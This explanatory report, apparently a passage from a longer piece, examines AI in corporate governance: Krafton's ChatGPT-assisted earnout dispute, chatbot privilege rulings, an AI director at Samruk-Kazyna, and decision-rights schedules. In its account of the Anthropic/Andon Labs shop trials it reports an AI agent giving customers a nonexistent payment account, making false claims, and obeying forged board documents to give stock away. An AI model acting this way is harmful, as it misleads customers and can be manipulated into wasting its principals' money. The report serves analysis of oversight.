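| Offer key staff money to stay, and line up replacements | Later put the head of another Krafton studio in charge part-time; the judgment mentions no retention payments, and key staff left |
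| Combine hard and soft approaches so that moderates in the studio push for compromise | Negotiated with Gill over a buyout while keeping control of Steam |

The negotiations stalled. On 27 June Yoon told Kim that it "might actually be easier to just do a takeover". Kim replied, "Set a date."

On 1 July Krafton sent all three key employees letters of dismissal. The only reason it gave was that they intended to release *Subnautica 2* too early. Gill's replacement had never played one of the studio's games. Krafton also removed the three from the studio's board, and the new board resolved that nobody could release the game without a majority board vote.

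### What the court decided

Fortis Advisors, a firm representing the studio's former shareholders, sued on 10 July. Krafton then stopped citing the game's readiness as a reason for the dismissals. It argued instead that Cleveland and McGuire had secretly semi-retired while Gill covered for them, and that all three had downloaded large amounts of company data.

Both complaints were partly true. After an earlier game failed, Cleveland cut his work for the studio to about four hours a week, mostly on a possible *Subnautica* film. McGuire moved to projects on the social effects of games. In June 2025, as they came to expect a takeover, the two founders together copied more than 170,000 files, and Gill copied his email and other documents.

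But the contract required an intentional act of dishonesty, which Will read to mean that the person must have aimed to deceive. The founders had told Krafton about their new roles. They had cut their salaries from nearly $400,000 to $100,000, and Gill had entered the cuts in Krafton's personnel system. Will thought the downloads were wrong, but the three had made them to protect the studio's work, kept the files confidential and returned them.

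Krafton's more understandable grievance was that it had paid for two celebrated game designers who then largely stopped designing games. But its contract did not require them to continue. If either founder resigned, the revenue counted towards the earnout would fall by only $1 million, reducing the payment by about $3 million at most.

On 16 March 2026, Will held that Krafton had breached the purchase agreement by dismissing the three without cause and by taking operational control of the studio. Krafton had to reinstate Gill, restore his access to Steam and let him decide when to release the game in early access. The founders did not get their jobs back, because one key employee was enough under the contract to preserve the right of control. As owner, Krafton could still choose the studio's directors, but it could not use the board to obstruct Gill. Gill had been out for 258 days, so the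 judge extended the earnout deadline by the same period, to 15 September 2026, and kept the sellers' option to extend it by another six months.

The judgment sets no rule about using AI. Krafton would also have breached the contract if a consultant had written the no-deal strategy. The case also didn't depend on the business judgment rule, which doesn't release a company from its contracts. The judge reserved a second phase of the case for deciding whether Krafton had wrongfully reduced the earnout and owed damages.

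### The settlement

That second phase never took place. *Subnautica 2* came out in mid-May 2026 and sold more than 4 million copies in five days, according to the Korean news report *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의* (문, 2026). Krafton announced on 1 July that the two sides had agreed to end the lawsuit, but did not disclose the terms.

Gill described some of them to Bloomberg. He would leave again, by mutual agreement, and an outsider would replace him. Engadget's *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again* quotes him as saying that the development team would be "compensated significantly more" than the original deal provided. All the studio's staff, including people who had joined after the acquisition, would receive bonuses in three annual instalments. If Gill is right, Krafton may have paid more than if it had let the August release go ahead, in addition to going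 through a year of litigation. 문 (2026) reports in *[종합] 크래프톤, 상반기 역대 최대 실적 …'PUBG·서브노티카2' 쌍끌이* that Krafton made a net loss in the second quarter of 2026, partly because of the earnout, although its revenue and operating profit for the half-year were record highs.

The Next Web's *Krafton agrees to pay Subnautica 2 bonuses* (2026) argues that the game's success effectively proved the dismissed executives right. The success supports their belief that the game would sell. But the game came out nine months later than they had planned, after further work, so its success doesn't show that the August version was ready. The judge doubted that Krafton sincerely thought that version unready, since some of Krafton's staff had supported releasing it. In any case, the contract left the release decision to the studio.

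Kim had to account for his conduct in court, and the company bore the consequences. He was still presenting Krafton's results as chief executive in November 2026, according to *크래프톤, 영업이익 35.5% 줄었는데 게임스컴 신작 5종 내년 전부 출시 예고* (정, 2026).

### Where the human check failed

People made every decision in this case. Kim decided what Krafton would do, and Krafton's staff carried out his decisions. ChatGPT could not lock a Steam account or dismiss anyone.

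Automation bias is a poor description of Kim's behaviour, because he rejected ChatGPT's first answer, which agreed with Park's warning, and used the later ones, which served his purpose. If he had followed the first answer, Krafton might have avoided the lawsuit. Park and ChatGPT had apparently reached similar conclusions separately, so Kim should have given their agreement some weight, but he treated both answers as obstacles.

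Requiring a human to approve every AI recommendation would have changed nothing here, because Kim, in Fama and Jensen's terms, both initiated the takeover and ratified it. The judgment describes no review by Krafton's board before the dismissals. Park understood the contract and said what was wrong with the idea, but she could only advise. A director who had read Park's messages and had the power to refuse would have been a more useful check than further questions to ChatGPT.

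The contract gave the studio's key employees formal authority over the launch, so they had a right to refuse. But Krafton controlled access to Steam, which gave it real authority over whether the game came out. Gill repeatedly asked for that access back, and Oliveira told him privately that Kim did not intend to return it. It took a court order to return real authority to the employees. Anyone who relies on a decision right in a contract should therefore ask who controls the accounts and systems needed to use it.

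### Would Kim have done it anyway?

According to Fortune (2026), the court found that Kim used ChatGPT to engineer Gill's removal. One could argue that Kim wanted to avoid the payment from the start and that the chatbot only helped.

Much of the evidence supports this. Kim resented the contract before he consulted ChatGPT, and he was already considering dismissals when Park warned him on 2 June. The part of the no-deal strategy quoted in the judgment doesn't recommend dismissing the three. The message to fans may not have been ChatGPT's idea either, because Yoon circulated a draft announcement on 4 June and the judgment gives no date for the chatbot's strategy. Krafton's own managers and lawyers did most of the work, so Kim could presumably have got a similar plan from them.

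But the chatbot did influence what happened. It suggested the task force, and its advice to lock down the publishing rights was the basis for the step that stopped the studio from releasing the game. That step was part of the second breach the judge found, the seizure of operational control. ChatGPT also gave Kim a plan when the colleague who knew the deal best was advising caution. To get such a plan from an employee, a chief executive has to reveal the aim to someone who may object, refuse or tell the board. With a chatbot, the chief executive can avoid this, at least until sharing the result.

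ChatGPT therefore probably influenced how Krafton acted more than whether it acted. That makes the chatbot less to blame, but it also means that a more accurate chatbot might not have helped, since Kim had already received an accurate answer and disregarded it. The judge did not have to decide how much ChatGPT had influenced Krafton, because the dismissals breached the contract whoever thought of them.

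### The deleted conversations

Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT conversations, including the one about cancelling the earnout. The court still learned of ChatGPT's answer about the earnout because Kim had reported it to Park in a Slack message. The no-deal strategy survived because he had sent it to Yoon.

Will mentioned the deletions in a footnote and did not say whether they counted against Krafton. Other companies could still be penalised for similar deletions, since courts can punish a party for destroying evidence when it expects a lawsuit, and Park had raised the possibility of litigation at the start of June. Deletion can also hurt the person who does it. The full conversations might have shown how Kim phrased his questions, whether ChatGPT repeated its warning, and which of them first proposed a takeover. Without them, neither Kim nor anyone else can use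 the record to show whether the chatbot misled him or he steered its advice.

The judge used the surviving material mainly as evidence of Krafton's purpose. Krafton had to prove that it would have dismissed the three for the downloads alone. The no-deal strategy, Kim's messages and the Project X documents showed that its real concern in June 2025 was the earnout, and the judge did not believe the executives who testified otherwise.

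The title of a law firm memo by Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, slightly overstates the role of the chats. They made the motive harder to deny, but Krafton would probably have lost without them. It had abandoned the only reason in its dismissal letters, its replacement reasons did not meet the contract's definition of cause, and Kim had complained about the earnout in messages to Park.

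### Are conversations with a chatbot privileged?

Attorney-client privilege allows a client to keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of evidence. The Krafton judgment contains no ruling on whether this privilege could cover Kim's conversations with the chatbot. A month earlier, a federal judge in New York had considered whether it could cover a person's conversations with a chatbot, in what he believed was the first American case to raise that question.

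Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, faced charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. FBI agents later seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read them.

The privilege covers confidential communications between client and lawyer made to obtain or give legal advice. Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim. Rakoff also held that the exchanges were not confidential, because the privacy policy of Anthropic, Claude's developer, allowed the company to collect them, train its models on them and disclose them to third parties. It was less clear whether Heppner was seeking legal advice, since he said he had used Claude so that he could talk to his lawyers.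 But they had not told him to use it, and Claude disclaims giving legal advice. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff rejected this argument because Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the reports, and the reports did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time.

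According to a footnote, if Heppner had typed privileged information from his lawyers into Claude, he had waived the privilege over it. On this reasoning, an executive who pastes a lawyer's memo about an acquisition into a public chatbot could lose the right to keep its contents from an opponent.

The ruling is narrower than some commentary suggested. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026), a law firm's analysis, stresses that the court applied ordinary rules and did not hold that using AI automatically waives privilege. Rakoff thought Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent if they had directed Heppner to use it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a public-interest law group, adds that the decision left open whether a non-public tool or a different privacy policy would change the result, which matters for companies that pay for AI systems with stronger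 confidentiality terms.

Other lawyers and judges disagree with parts of the Heppner ruling. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) call the ruling flawed and ask whether a defendant who uses an AI translator to communicate with a lawyer would also lose the privilege. According to AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner*, a federal court in Michigan protected AI-assisted work product in a civil case, *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The party had used ChatGPT while representing herself, so no lawyer could have directed the work. The federal rule for civil cases also covers documents that a party prepares for litigation without a lawyer, which gives a company in a civil dispute a better argument than Heppner had.

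None of these rulings binds the Delaware Court of Chancery. But even a court that rejected *Heppner* would have little reason to protect most of what executives ask a chatbot about a deal. Executives who ask what a target is worth or how hard to bargain are seeking business advice, which is generally not privileged even when a lawyer gives it.

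## What happens when an AI is given a vote or the top job?

ChatGPT had no formal position at Krafton. A few organisations have gone further and given an AI system a board seat, a vote, or an executive's powers. The best documented case is Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence (SKAI), which is on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna. Mark Freebairn of the search firm Odgers told Birchall that other boards have given a bot a seat and a vote, but called the practice "very uncommon".

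### SKAI's first months on the board

Samruk-Kazyna is the fund that manages Kazakhstan's national companies. The government is its only shareholder and elects its directors, and the prime minister chairs the board. The government elected SKAI to the board on 26 September 2025, and the fund presented it to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev at a technology forum shortly afterwards. Samruk-Kazyna's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), described SKAI as the region's first digital independent director with voting rights.

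SKAI uses Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model, and runs on a supercomputer at Kazakhtelecom, a telecoms company in the fund's portfolio. The fund gave it the material on every matter the board had considered since 2008, as well as internal rules and outside regulations. The fund says that SKAI "has undergone appropriate training", which could mean that engineers adjusted the model or only that SKAI can search these documents. Old board papers are a good source of precedents but are less useful for learning which decisions were right, because they record what the directors chose and not necessarily how it turned out.

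SKAI first took part in a meeting in October 2025, when the board reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI reported that purchases from Kazakh producers had risen by 75% to 721 billion tenge, under 7,227 contracts with 497 producers, and predicted that the fund would comfortably exceed its procurement plan for the year.

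The comparison figure for the same months of 2024 looks wrong, because 414 contracts with 516 producers would mean more producers than contracts. The error could have come from SKAI, the fund's records or whoever wrote the press release. The government's version, the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), gives the same figure, so several people apparently passed it on without noticing.

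An analyst can read out procurement statistics without a seat on the board. Birchall reports that Nurlan Zhakupov, then the fund's chief executive, said SKAI "voted on all the items" at this meeting, but the two official accounts don't mention a vote.

By the end of 2025, SKAI had taken part in six of the seven board meetings held since it joined, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. Sixteen of the board's 21 meetings that year were "absentee" meetings, in which directors send in ballots without gathering. If that pattern held after September, SKAI mostly took part in votes without a discussion. The fund's annual report credits SKAI with "more informed and substantiated decision-making" but gives no example of a decision SKAI changed.

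### What one vote can change

The board decides by simple majority. It had six human members just before SKAI joined, according to the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) notice *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025). If everyone voted, SKAI could settle a question only when the people split 3–3. If each of the six independently had a 90% chance of supporting a proposal, they would split evenly about 1.5% of the time. Directors who discuss a proposal beforehand probably split even less often.

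A seventh person joined in December 2025, which changed what SKAI's vote could do. If the seven people split 4–3, SKAI can now tie the vote by siding with the minority, and the outcome then depends on whether the chair has a casting vote. The number of people fell to six in March 2026 and returned to seven in April, so the power of SKAI's vote has changed several times without anyone deciding to change it.

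Even these cases may be mostly theoretical. The government can remove any director before their term ends, and its prime minister chairs the meetings, so a proposal it opposed would be unlikely to reach a close vote.

Who controls SKAI matters more. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that people will set its prompts and that outsiders will never learn how those prompts are worded. If those people work for the fund's management, management has some influence over a vote on the board that supervises it. A human director can also be loyal to management, but colleagues can question that director and see how they vote over the years. Those colleagues might not notice a change to SKAI's prompts.

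The fund also uses the name SKAI for a wider set of AI assistants it's developing for procurement, finance, investments and four other areas, and it plans to combine them into one. If the board member is part of the same system, SKAI could help managers prepare an acquisition and then vote on it. That would undo the separation between initiation and ratification that Fama and Jensen describe, at least for SKAI's vote.

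The fund has become more careful about calling SKAI independent. In 2025 it told the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director. But Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, a later page from its sustainability reporting, counts four independent directors, all human, on a board of eight and lists SKAI only as a member.

### Is the appointment lawful?

Birchall reports that Kazakhstan's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law, but doesn't give the regulator's reasons. The most likely basis is Article 54(1) of the law on joint-stock companies, under which "a member of the board of directors may only be a natural person." Delaware and Germany have similar rules.

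Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, a law firm's analysis, reports that when an association of minority shareholders questioned the appointment, the fund pointed to the separate law that governs it, under which the board consists of a chair and members "elected by the Fund's sole shareholder". Ospanov replies that this establishes who elects the directors but not who is eligible. The fund's law also states that the general company law applies unless it provides otherwise, and it contains no other rule on eligibility. On the fund's reading, the government could presumably also elect a company as a director, which Kazakhstan's general company law doesn't allow. Ospanov's argument is stronger, though no court appears to have ruled on the question.

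If the appointment is invalid, decisions that SKAI took part in could be challenged in court under Article 58. Directors can challenge a decision adopted in breach of the required procedure if they voted against it or did not take part. Shareholders can challenge a decision that breaks the law or the charter and harms their interests or the company's.

At Samruk-Kazyna, neither the shareholder nor the directors have much reason to sue. The government is the only shareholder and appointed SKAI, and the directors owe their seats to it. A court might also uphold a decision that had a clear majority without SKAI's vote. The risk seems greatest when a decision needed SKAI's vote for a majority or its presence for a quorum (the minimum number of directors who must take part).

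Absentee ballots are a particular problem because somebody has to upload SKAI's documents, configure the system and submit its ballot. Directors may not delegate their duties, and Ospanov thinks a court could treat this as delegation. It's also unclear whether SKAI's ballot should count towards the quorum.

Even a small risk can be expensive for outsiders, because the board decides on matters such as large bond issues and buying or selling stakes of 10% or more in other companies. A company that sells a business to the fund needs to know that the fund's approval will stand. Ospanov advises investors dealing with the group to consider asking for a written promise of compensation if a decision involving SKAI proves invalid on procedural grounds. A non-voting adviser could give the board the same analysis without creating this problem.

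### A pilot with no end date

In June 2026 the fund's railway company, Kazakhstan Temir Zholy, applied to list its shares in Hong Kong. The section of its draft prospectus titled *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* describes SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis", appointed to improve transparency and the quality of decisions. The October 2025 announcement had not called the appointment a pilot.

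The draft gives no end date for the pilot, no measure of success, and no indication of whether SKAI still votes. It also lists seven board members, although the fund's page shows eight. Readers can therefore infer little about SKAI's powers from the word "pilot". It may be more cautious wording for foreign investors, since a company can face legal trouble over a misleading prospectus. The label also doesn't obviously help with Article 54(1), because a director serving a trial period is still a director.

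On 1 December 2026 the government appointed Zhenis Kassymbek to head the fund's management board, the post Zhakupov held when he promoted SKAI as a "quantum leap". Kemelova (2026), in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, reports that President Tokayev criticised "ineffective boards of directors" the same day and ordered a package of reforms within a month. But Tokayev also said the fund should lead in adopting advanced technology. The article doesn't mention SKAI.

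The change of chief executive does not remove SKAI, because the government, not the head of the fund, elects the directors. But SKAI has lost its most visible supporter, and the reforms could easily change the board. By 31 March 2027, the government must also assess the performance of the fund's management board and the heads of its companies. Kemelova describes this assessment as covering executives, so it may not show whether SKAI has been useful.

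### Systems without a vote, and a claim from 2014

Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company (IHC) avoided the question of who may be a director by giving an AI system a role without a vote. In 2024 it created the position of AI observer for Aiden Insight, a system developed by the technology company G42. Aiden Insight follows the board's discussions in real time, identifies the main themes, and offers analysis and recommendations. Fergana News reports that a second version in 2025 added live news, quick access to financial indicators and analysis of IHC's whole portfolio. These descriptions of the product's features don't show that it stopped, started or altered an investment.

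An AI observer may have more influence than a voting member. SKAI's vote matters only when the human members are almost evenly divided, whereas a convincing comment during a discussion can change several votes. Aiden Insight could therefore have considerable real authority as an observer, especially if several directors have no other source of analysis. Limiting an AI to observer status deals with the legal problem but does not necessarily limit the AI's influence.

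In 2014, before today's language models existed, a Hong Kong investment firm called Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board, with a vote on investments. Fergana News calls this the first official appointment of an AI to a company's board, but names no investment that the program approved or blocked, so it is safer to treat the appointment as a claim by the firm. The partners of a small investment firm can agree to count a program's output as a vote, and can drop that agreement whenever it becomes inconvenient.

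### An AI that runs the whole company

Skyfall AI, a startup, wants to give its system an executive's powers. Its founders previously built Maluuba, an AI company that Microsoft bought in 2017. In July 2026 Skyfall announced that it would buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and let its AI run it. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), which summarises a report in Forbes, describes the division of powers:

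| The AI controls | People keep |
|---|---|
| Pricing and marketing | Signing the acquisition documents |
| Customer support | Setting up banking |
| Finance and operations | Filing taxes |

The people in the right-hand column would do what the law requires of them, but all the business decisions would be in the left-hand column. Their signatures would be a formality, though a deliberate and public one. Skyfall would own the business, so the people who chose to delegate the decisions would bear most of the financial loss from bad ones. This weakens Fama and Jensen's argument for separating proposals from approval. Employees and customers would also bear some of the risk, without having chosen it.

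Skyfall aims to double the company's revenue within six months and has promised to document the experiment publicly, including any failures. Even if it had bought a business on the day of the announcement, the six months would not end until January 2027, so the plan is not yet evidence that an AI can do the job.

The revenue target is also a weak test, because a company can raise revenue by cutting prices or spending heavily on advertising while losing money on every sale. Profit would be more informative, especially if compared with the profits of similar businesses that Skyfall considered but did not buy.

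Before Skyfall, the Chinese gaming company NetDragon Websoft appointed a virtual executive called Tang Yu as a rotating chief executive. PYMNTS includes the appointment among attempts that fell short.

### Shops run by AI agents

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run small businesses, put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. For about a month, the AI, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people moved the goods.

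The shop lost money. Anthropic reported that employees talked Claudius into discounts and that it sold metal cubes at a loss. For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

Later in 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs used newer models, gave Claudius better tools and added a second AI agent, called Seymour Cash, as its chief executive. Sales and profits improved. Anthropic attributed this more to the tools and stricter procedures than to Seymour Cash, which approved most requests to treat customers generously. Both agents ran on Claude, so the second was not a very independent check on the first. They were prepared to agree a fixed price for a future delivery of onions until an employee pointed out that American law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958.

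A trial in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom went worse. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in the red after journalists persuaded Claudius to give away stock, including a PlayStation. When Seymour Cash tried to restore order, a journalist produced forged documents in which the company's board suspended Seymour Cash's authority. The agents eventually accepted them, and prices went back to zero.

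The forged documents are the part most relevant to larger companies. The agents had been told who was in charge but could not reliably check whether a new instruction came from someone with the right to give it. A human manager can also fall for a forgery, but would probably call a director before giving away the stock. An AI agent that can commit a company's money needs a secure way to confirm who is instructing it, rather than having to judge by how official a document looks.

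These trials used 2025 models, and many of the customers were trying to trick the agents for fun, so the results are weak evidence of how well late-2026 models would run a shop. The trials are more useful for identifying the kinds of mistakes to test for, and they involved actual prices, purchases and losses.

### Who could overrule the AI, and who answered for it?

People could overrule the AI in all of these cases, but not always at the moment of decision.

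| Case | Who could overrule the AI | Who answered for the outcome | Sign that it changed a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKAI | The other directors, by outvoting it; the government, by removing it | The human directors and the government | None in the fund's accounts of its work |
| Aiden Insight | IHC's directors, by ignoring it | The same directors | None in the descriptions of its features |
| VITAL | The firm's partners | The same partners | Only the claim that it had a vote |
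| Skyfall's planned purchase | Skyfall, as the owner | Skyfall | No results yet |
| Andon Labs' shops | The people running the trials | The same people, who also covered the losses | Clear, because the agents set the prices and chose the stock |

The AI's decisions are easiest to identify in the office shops, where it had the most freedom and the least money. On a board, its contribution is hard to separate from everyone else's. When a unanimous vote includes SKAI, it may have persuaded the directors, agreed with them, or been ignored.

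The fund could tell these explanations apart by asking directors to record their views before and after they see SKAI's recommendations. It could also keep those recommendations and compare them with the board's decisions. A tally of SKAI's votes would be much less useful, because SKAI may have learned from 17 years of board papers what the directors usually decide.

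## How can decision rights be divided and written down?

At Krafton, the executive who saw the problem could advise but not refuse. At Samruk-Kazyna, outsiders can't tell who controls the AI board member's instructions. A company can specify who may refuse and who controls an AI's instructions in its authority schedule, which normally lists who may approve a purchase and up to what amount. Once an AI does much of the work before approval, the schedule has to cover that work too.

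### Sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk

In June 2026, researchers at the MIT Center for Information Systems Research (MIT CISR) published *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, which sets out the AI Decision Matrix, a method for deciding how people and AI should share a decision. The matrix has two dimensions, ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is how far the data leave the answer open to interpretation. Risk is how much damage a wrong decision would do. High-risk decisions are often harder to reverse.

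The researchers also split each decision into three activities. Framing means defining the problem, the assumptions and what would count as success. Acting means gathering information, comparing options, recommending or authorising one, and carrying it out. Learning means monitoring the results, holding someone accountable for them, and improving the process.

| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Framing | Acting | Learning |
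|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Fixed in advance | AI | AI, while a human process owner watches for patterns |
| Consequential | Low | High | Leaders set the risk tolerance and limits | AI, while people monitor it and handle exceptions | A human risk owner |
| Exploratory | High | Low | People and AI together | AI, while people monitor it | The people using the AI |
| Strategic | High | High | Human executive sponsors | People, with support from AI | Human executive sponsors |

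An acquisition is a strategic decision. Sensible people with the same figures can disagree about what a target is worth, and a buyer that later finds it overpaid can't undo the purchase. Under the matrix, an executive should therefore decide why the company wants to buy and what to assume about the target, and later account for the result.

Some parts of the work belong to other types. Checking whether a contract lets a supplier end it after a takeover is consequential, because the answer is fairly clear and a mistake could be expensive. Suggesting possible targets looks exploratory, since people can still reject them. The matrix helps a company decide where to use AI, but it puts both drawing up the options and authorising one of them under "acting". A company could therefore follow it and still not settle who picks the shortlist and who approves the deal.

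### One New Zealand's network and finance agents

MIT CISR's main example is One New Zealand (One NZ), a telecoms company that was running more than 50 AI agents in early 2026. The strategic decision in this example is how to balance demand and capacity in the company's network. Fifteen agents analyse network data, others combine their findings, and a "power supervisor" agent recommends how to manage electricity use. People make the decision because it involves trade-offs between reliability, customer experience, cost and infrastructure priorities.

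A simpler agent does financial reconciliation, checking that different sets of financial records agree. MIT CISR classes this as consequential. The chief financial officer was the agent's accountable business owner, while a finance leader in the AI and data team developed it and managed it day to day. One NZ deploys an agent only if it has a named business owner who answers for its results. This rule also covers the network agents, but MIT CISR doesn't identify their owner.

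Naming an owner gives an accountability forum someone to question, which helps with what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. This works best when the owner can quickly find out whether the agent performs well. A finance chief can compare a reconciliation with the books, and a network operator soon notices an outage, but the owner of an AI that recommends acquisitions may wait years for comparable evidence.

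One NZ is also introducing more closed-loop automation across its network agents, which lets the system act on its own findings without waiting for a person. A decision can therefore stay in the strategic category while people do less of the work involved.

The matrix is a sensible way to sort decisions, but it rests on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, and there is no outcome data to show that companies that divide decisions this way make better ones. Many of the interviewees ran their company's technology or AI, and member companies fund the research centre.

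### Who recommends, agrees and decides

RAPID, a tool from the consulting firm Bain & Company, splits a decision more finely, into the five roles it is named after. Bain's *RAPID® Decision Making* defines these roles. The right-hand column below, which is not Bain's, applies a rule that an AI may recommend and give input, but may not agree or decide.

| Role | Task | May an AI hold it? |
|---|---|---|
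| Recommend | Gather input and propose a course of action | Yes, if a named executive adopts the proposal |
| Agree | Confirm that the proposal meets mandatory requirements, such as legal ones, before it goes to the decider | No |
| Perform | Carry out the decision | Only for steps that people have approved |
| Input | Supply facts, experience or expertise | Yes |
| Decide | Make the final choice and commit the organisation | No |

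This rule gives AI a larger role than Bain & Company's current guidance, which suggests AI only for the strictly advisory input role. The recommender typically does 80% of the work on a decision, and the proposal is usually accepted if the work is good. An AI recommender could therefore have most of the real authority over an acquisition without any right to decide.

Bain also wants only one recommender for each decision, someone the decider trusts and who can work things out with everyone else involved. An AI can draft the case, but the recommender should be an executive who adopts it and can defend it without going back to the system.

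The agree role needs more care when an AI writes the proposal. If the recommender and the person who must agree can't settle a dispute, Bain expects the recommender to tell the decider about it. An AI would then be describing an objection to its own proposal, and it might understate the objection or place it deep in a long document. The objector should therefore write to the board directly.

If AI is kept out of the agree role, a person has to sign off on each mandatory check. The drawback is that an AI may spot a legal problem that the lawyers missed, and the recommender is free to disregard its warning because the AI only provides input. A company can reduce this risk by requiring the executive who adopts the proposal to answer the AI's serious objections in writing.

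In Bain's current version, people in the agree role cannot block a decision. In an older version, *Who has the "D"?*, they had a veto, but anyone who used it had to offer an alternative or take the matter to the decider. The older rule suits acquisitions better. If Maria Park had held such a veto at Krafton, with the board as decider, the directors would have heard her warning before the dismissals, though they might still have ignored it.

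### A sample schedule for acquisitions

Two British companies publish lists of decisions that only their boards may take, though neither list mentions AI. *Responsibilities of the Board* (2026), from the investment company Caledonia, sets a £45 million limit for investments. *Schedule of matters reserved for the Board* (2026), from the services company Mitie, reserves "material" acquisitions for the board and leaves the details to a separate register. That register also sets the chief executive's limits and needs the board's approval.

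The schedule below adds AI to this kind of document. It is for an invented company worth about £1 billion, and it applies to deals that need the board's approval.

| Stage | AI may do alone | A named person must approve | Only the board may approve | Who may veto | Who may stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for buying | Collect market data | Chief executive: proposed strategy | Strategy and criteria for targets | Finance chief | Head of strategy |
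| Search | Find and rank companies | Head of acquisitions: shortlist and reasons for exclusions | Changes to the criteria | Chief executive | Head of acquisitions |
| Valuation | Calculate values from approved assumptions | Finance chief: forecasts, synergies and price range | Highest price | Finance chief | Finance chief |
| Due diligence | Sort documents and flag problems | General counsel: what the AI may read, and how to resolve each serious problem | Going ahead despite an unresolved serious problem | General counsel | General counsel |
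| Negotiation | Compare terms and draft replies | Chief executive: everything sent to the seller | A higher price limit or a change to a material term | Finance chief or general counsel | General counsel |
| Approval and signing | Compare the contract with the approved terms | Authorised officer: signature | The purchase and the contract | Shareholders, if they have a vote | Company secretary |
| Integration | Track progress and draft plans | Head of integration: job cuts and system changes | Major changes to the plan, and disputes with the sellers | General counsel | Head of integration |
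| Later review | Compare results with the board paper | Head of internal audit: findings | Any increase in what the AI may do | Audit committee | Head of internal audit |

An executive's veto holds up a proposal until the board has heard the objection, whereas stopping the system cuts off the AI but lets the deal continue. Bain & Company's *An Operating Model for the Age of AI* leaves it to people to decide which agents run, what they can access and when to intervene. The person with the right to stop a system also needs the password or switch that does it. Krafton's studio had a contractual right to release its game but no access to Steam. The deal team also needs to be able to carry on without the AI, or nobody will dare to stop it a week before a bid is due.

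The last row matters because an AI's powers tend to grow. Managers who have had a good year with a system will want to let it do more, and each extension may seem too small to take to the board. Mitie's board must approve changes to its own schedule, and a board could also require its approval for changes to the column on what AI may do alone.

### When a deal has to go to the board

Price alone is a poor test of which deals need the board, since a cheap purchase can be hard to undo or can benefit the person proposing it. The invented company therefore uses three tests. A deal that meets any condition in the right-hand column goes to the full board.

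| Test | An executive may approve | The board must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Total commitment below £20 million | £20 million or more, counting linked deals over the past 24 months |
| Reversibility | The company could get out within a year and lose no more than £5 million | A larger possible loss, or a type of business that is new to the company |
| Conflict of interest | Nobody who prepares or approves the deal gains from it personally, and the AI's supplier has no stake in it | Any such gain or stake |

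The price should include debts the buyer takes on and payments it may owe later. A limit based only on Krafton's upfront payment for Unknown Worlds would have left out a third of what the deal might cost. Caledonia avoids this by counting anything that "would or might commit" the company to spending or liability.

Some steps cost nothing but can't be undone. A company can't take back a message that tells a rival it is for sale, or retrieve a seller's confidential files once an outside AI provider has them. The schedule therefore requires a named person to approve messages to the seller and to decide what the AI may read. The company should apply both rules to smaller deals that don't go to the board.

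Conflicts of interest can involve the AI as well as the executives. For example, a bank might supply a valuation system and earn its fee only if the deal goes through. Mitie's board has a duty to ensure that "the influence of third parties does not compromise or override independent judgement". The drafters probably had large shareholders in mind, but a board could reasonably apply the same duty to a company that supplies its AI. Executives with a conflict should also stay out of framing the question for the AI, because if they write its instructions, they keep much of their influence even if they leave the room for the vote.

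Fixed tests will miss some decisions. Kim's takeover of the studio wasn't an acquisition, so a schedule limited to acquisitions would not have covered it. Mitie's board also has to approve any decision likely to have a material financial, operational, strategic or reputational impact. A clause like that would probably have covered the dismissals at the studio, although somebody still has to invoke it.

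Lower approval limits aren't always safer. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who has to study more proposals learns less about each one, so a board that insists on seeing every small purchase may approve the large ones with less thought.

### Who frames the question and picks the shortlist

Suppose 200 companies meet a buyer's criteria, an AI puts five of them on a shortlist, and the board buys one. The AI has rejected 195 companies and the board four. Many of the 195 were probably easy to rule out, so counting rejections exaggerates the AI's influence. But if the best target was among them, the board can't choose it, however carefully it reviews the final five.

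In *Is Strategic Decision-Making Still Human?*, Okeke and Abel (2026) review 62 works on AI and strategy and likewise locate power in both the final choice and the earlier filtering of options. Schrage and Kiron, who study how companies use AI to generate options, go further and expect that power over the environment in which people choose will matter more than power over individual decisions. They wrote their article in collaboration with Tata Consultancy Services, an IT services company, and support the claim with companies' accounts of their own systems. The claim also seems too strong for acquisitions, because a board can reject every option it is given.

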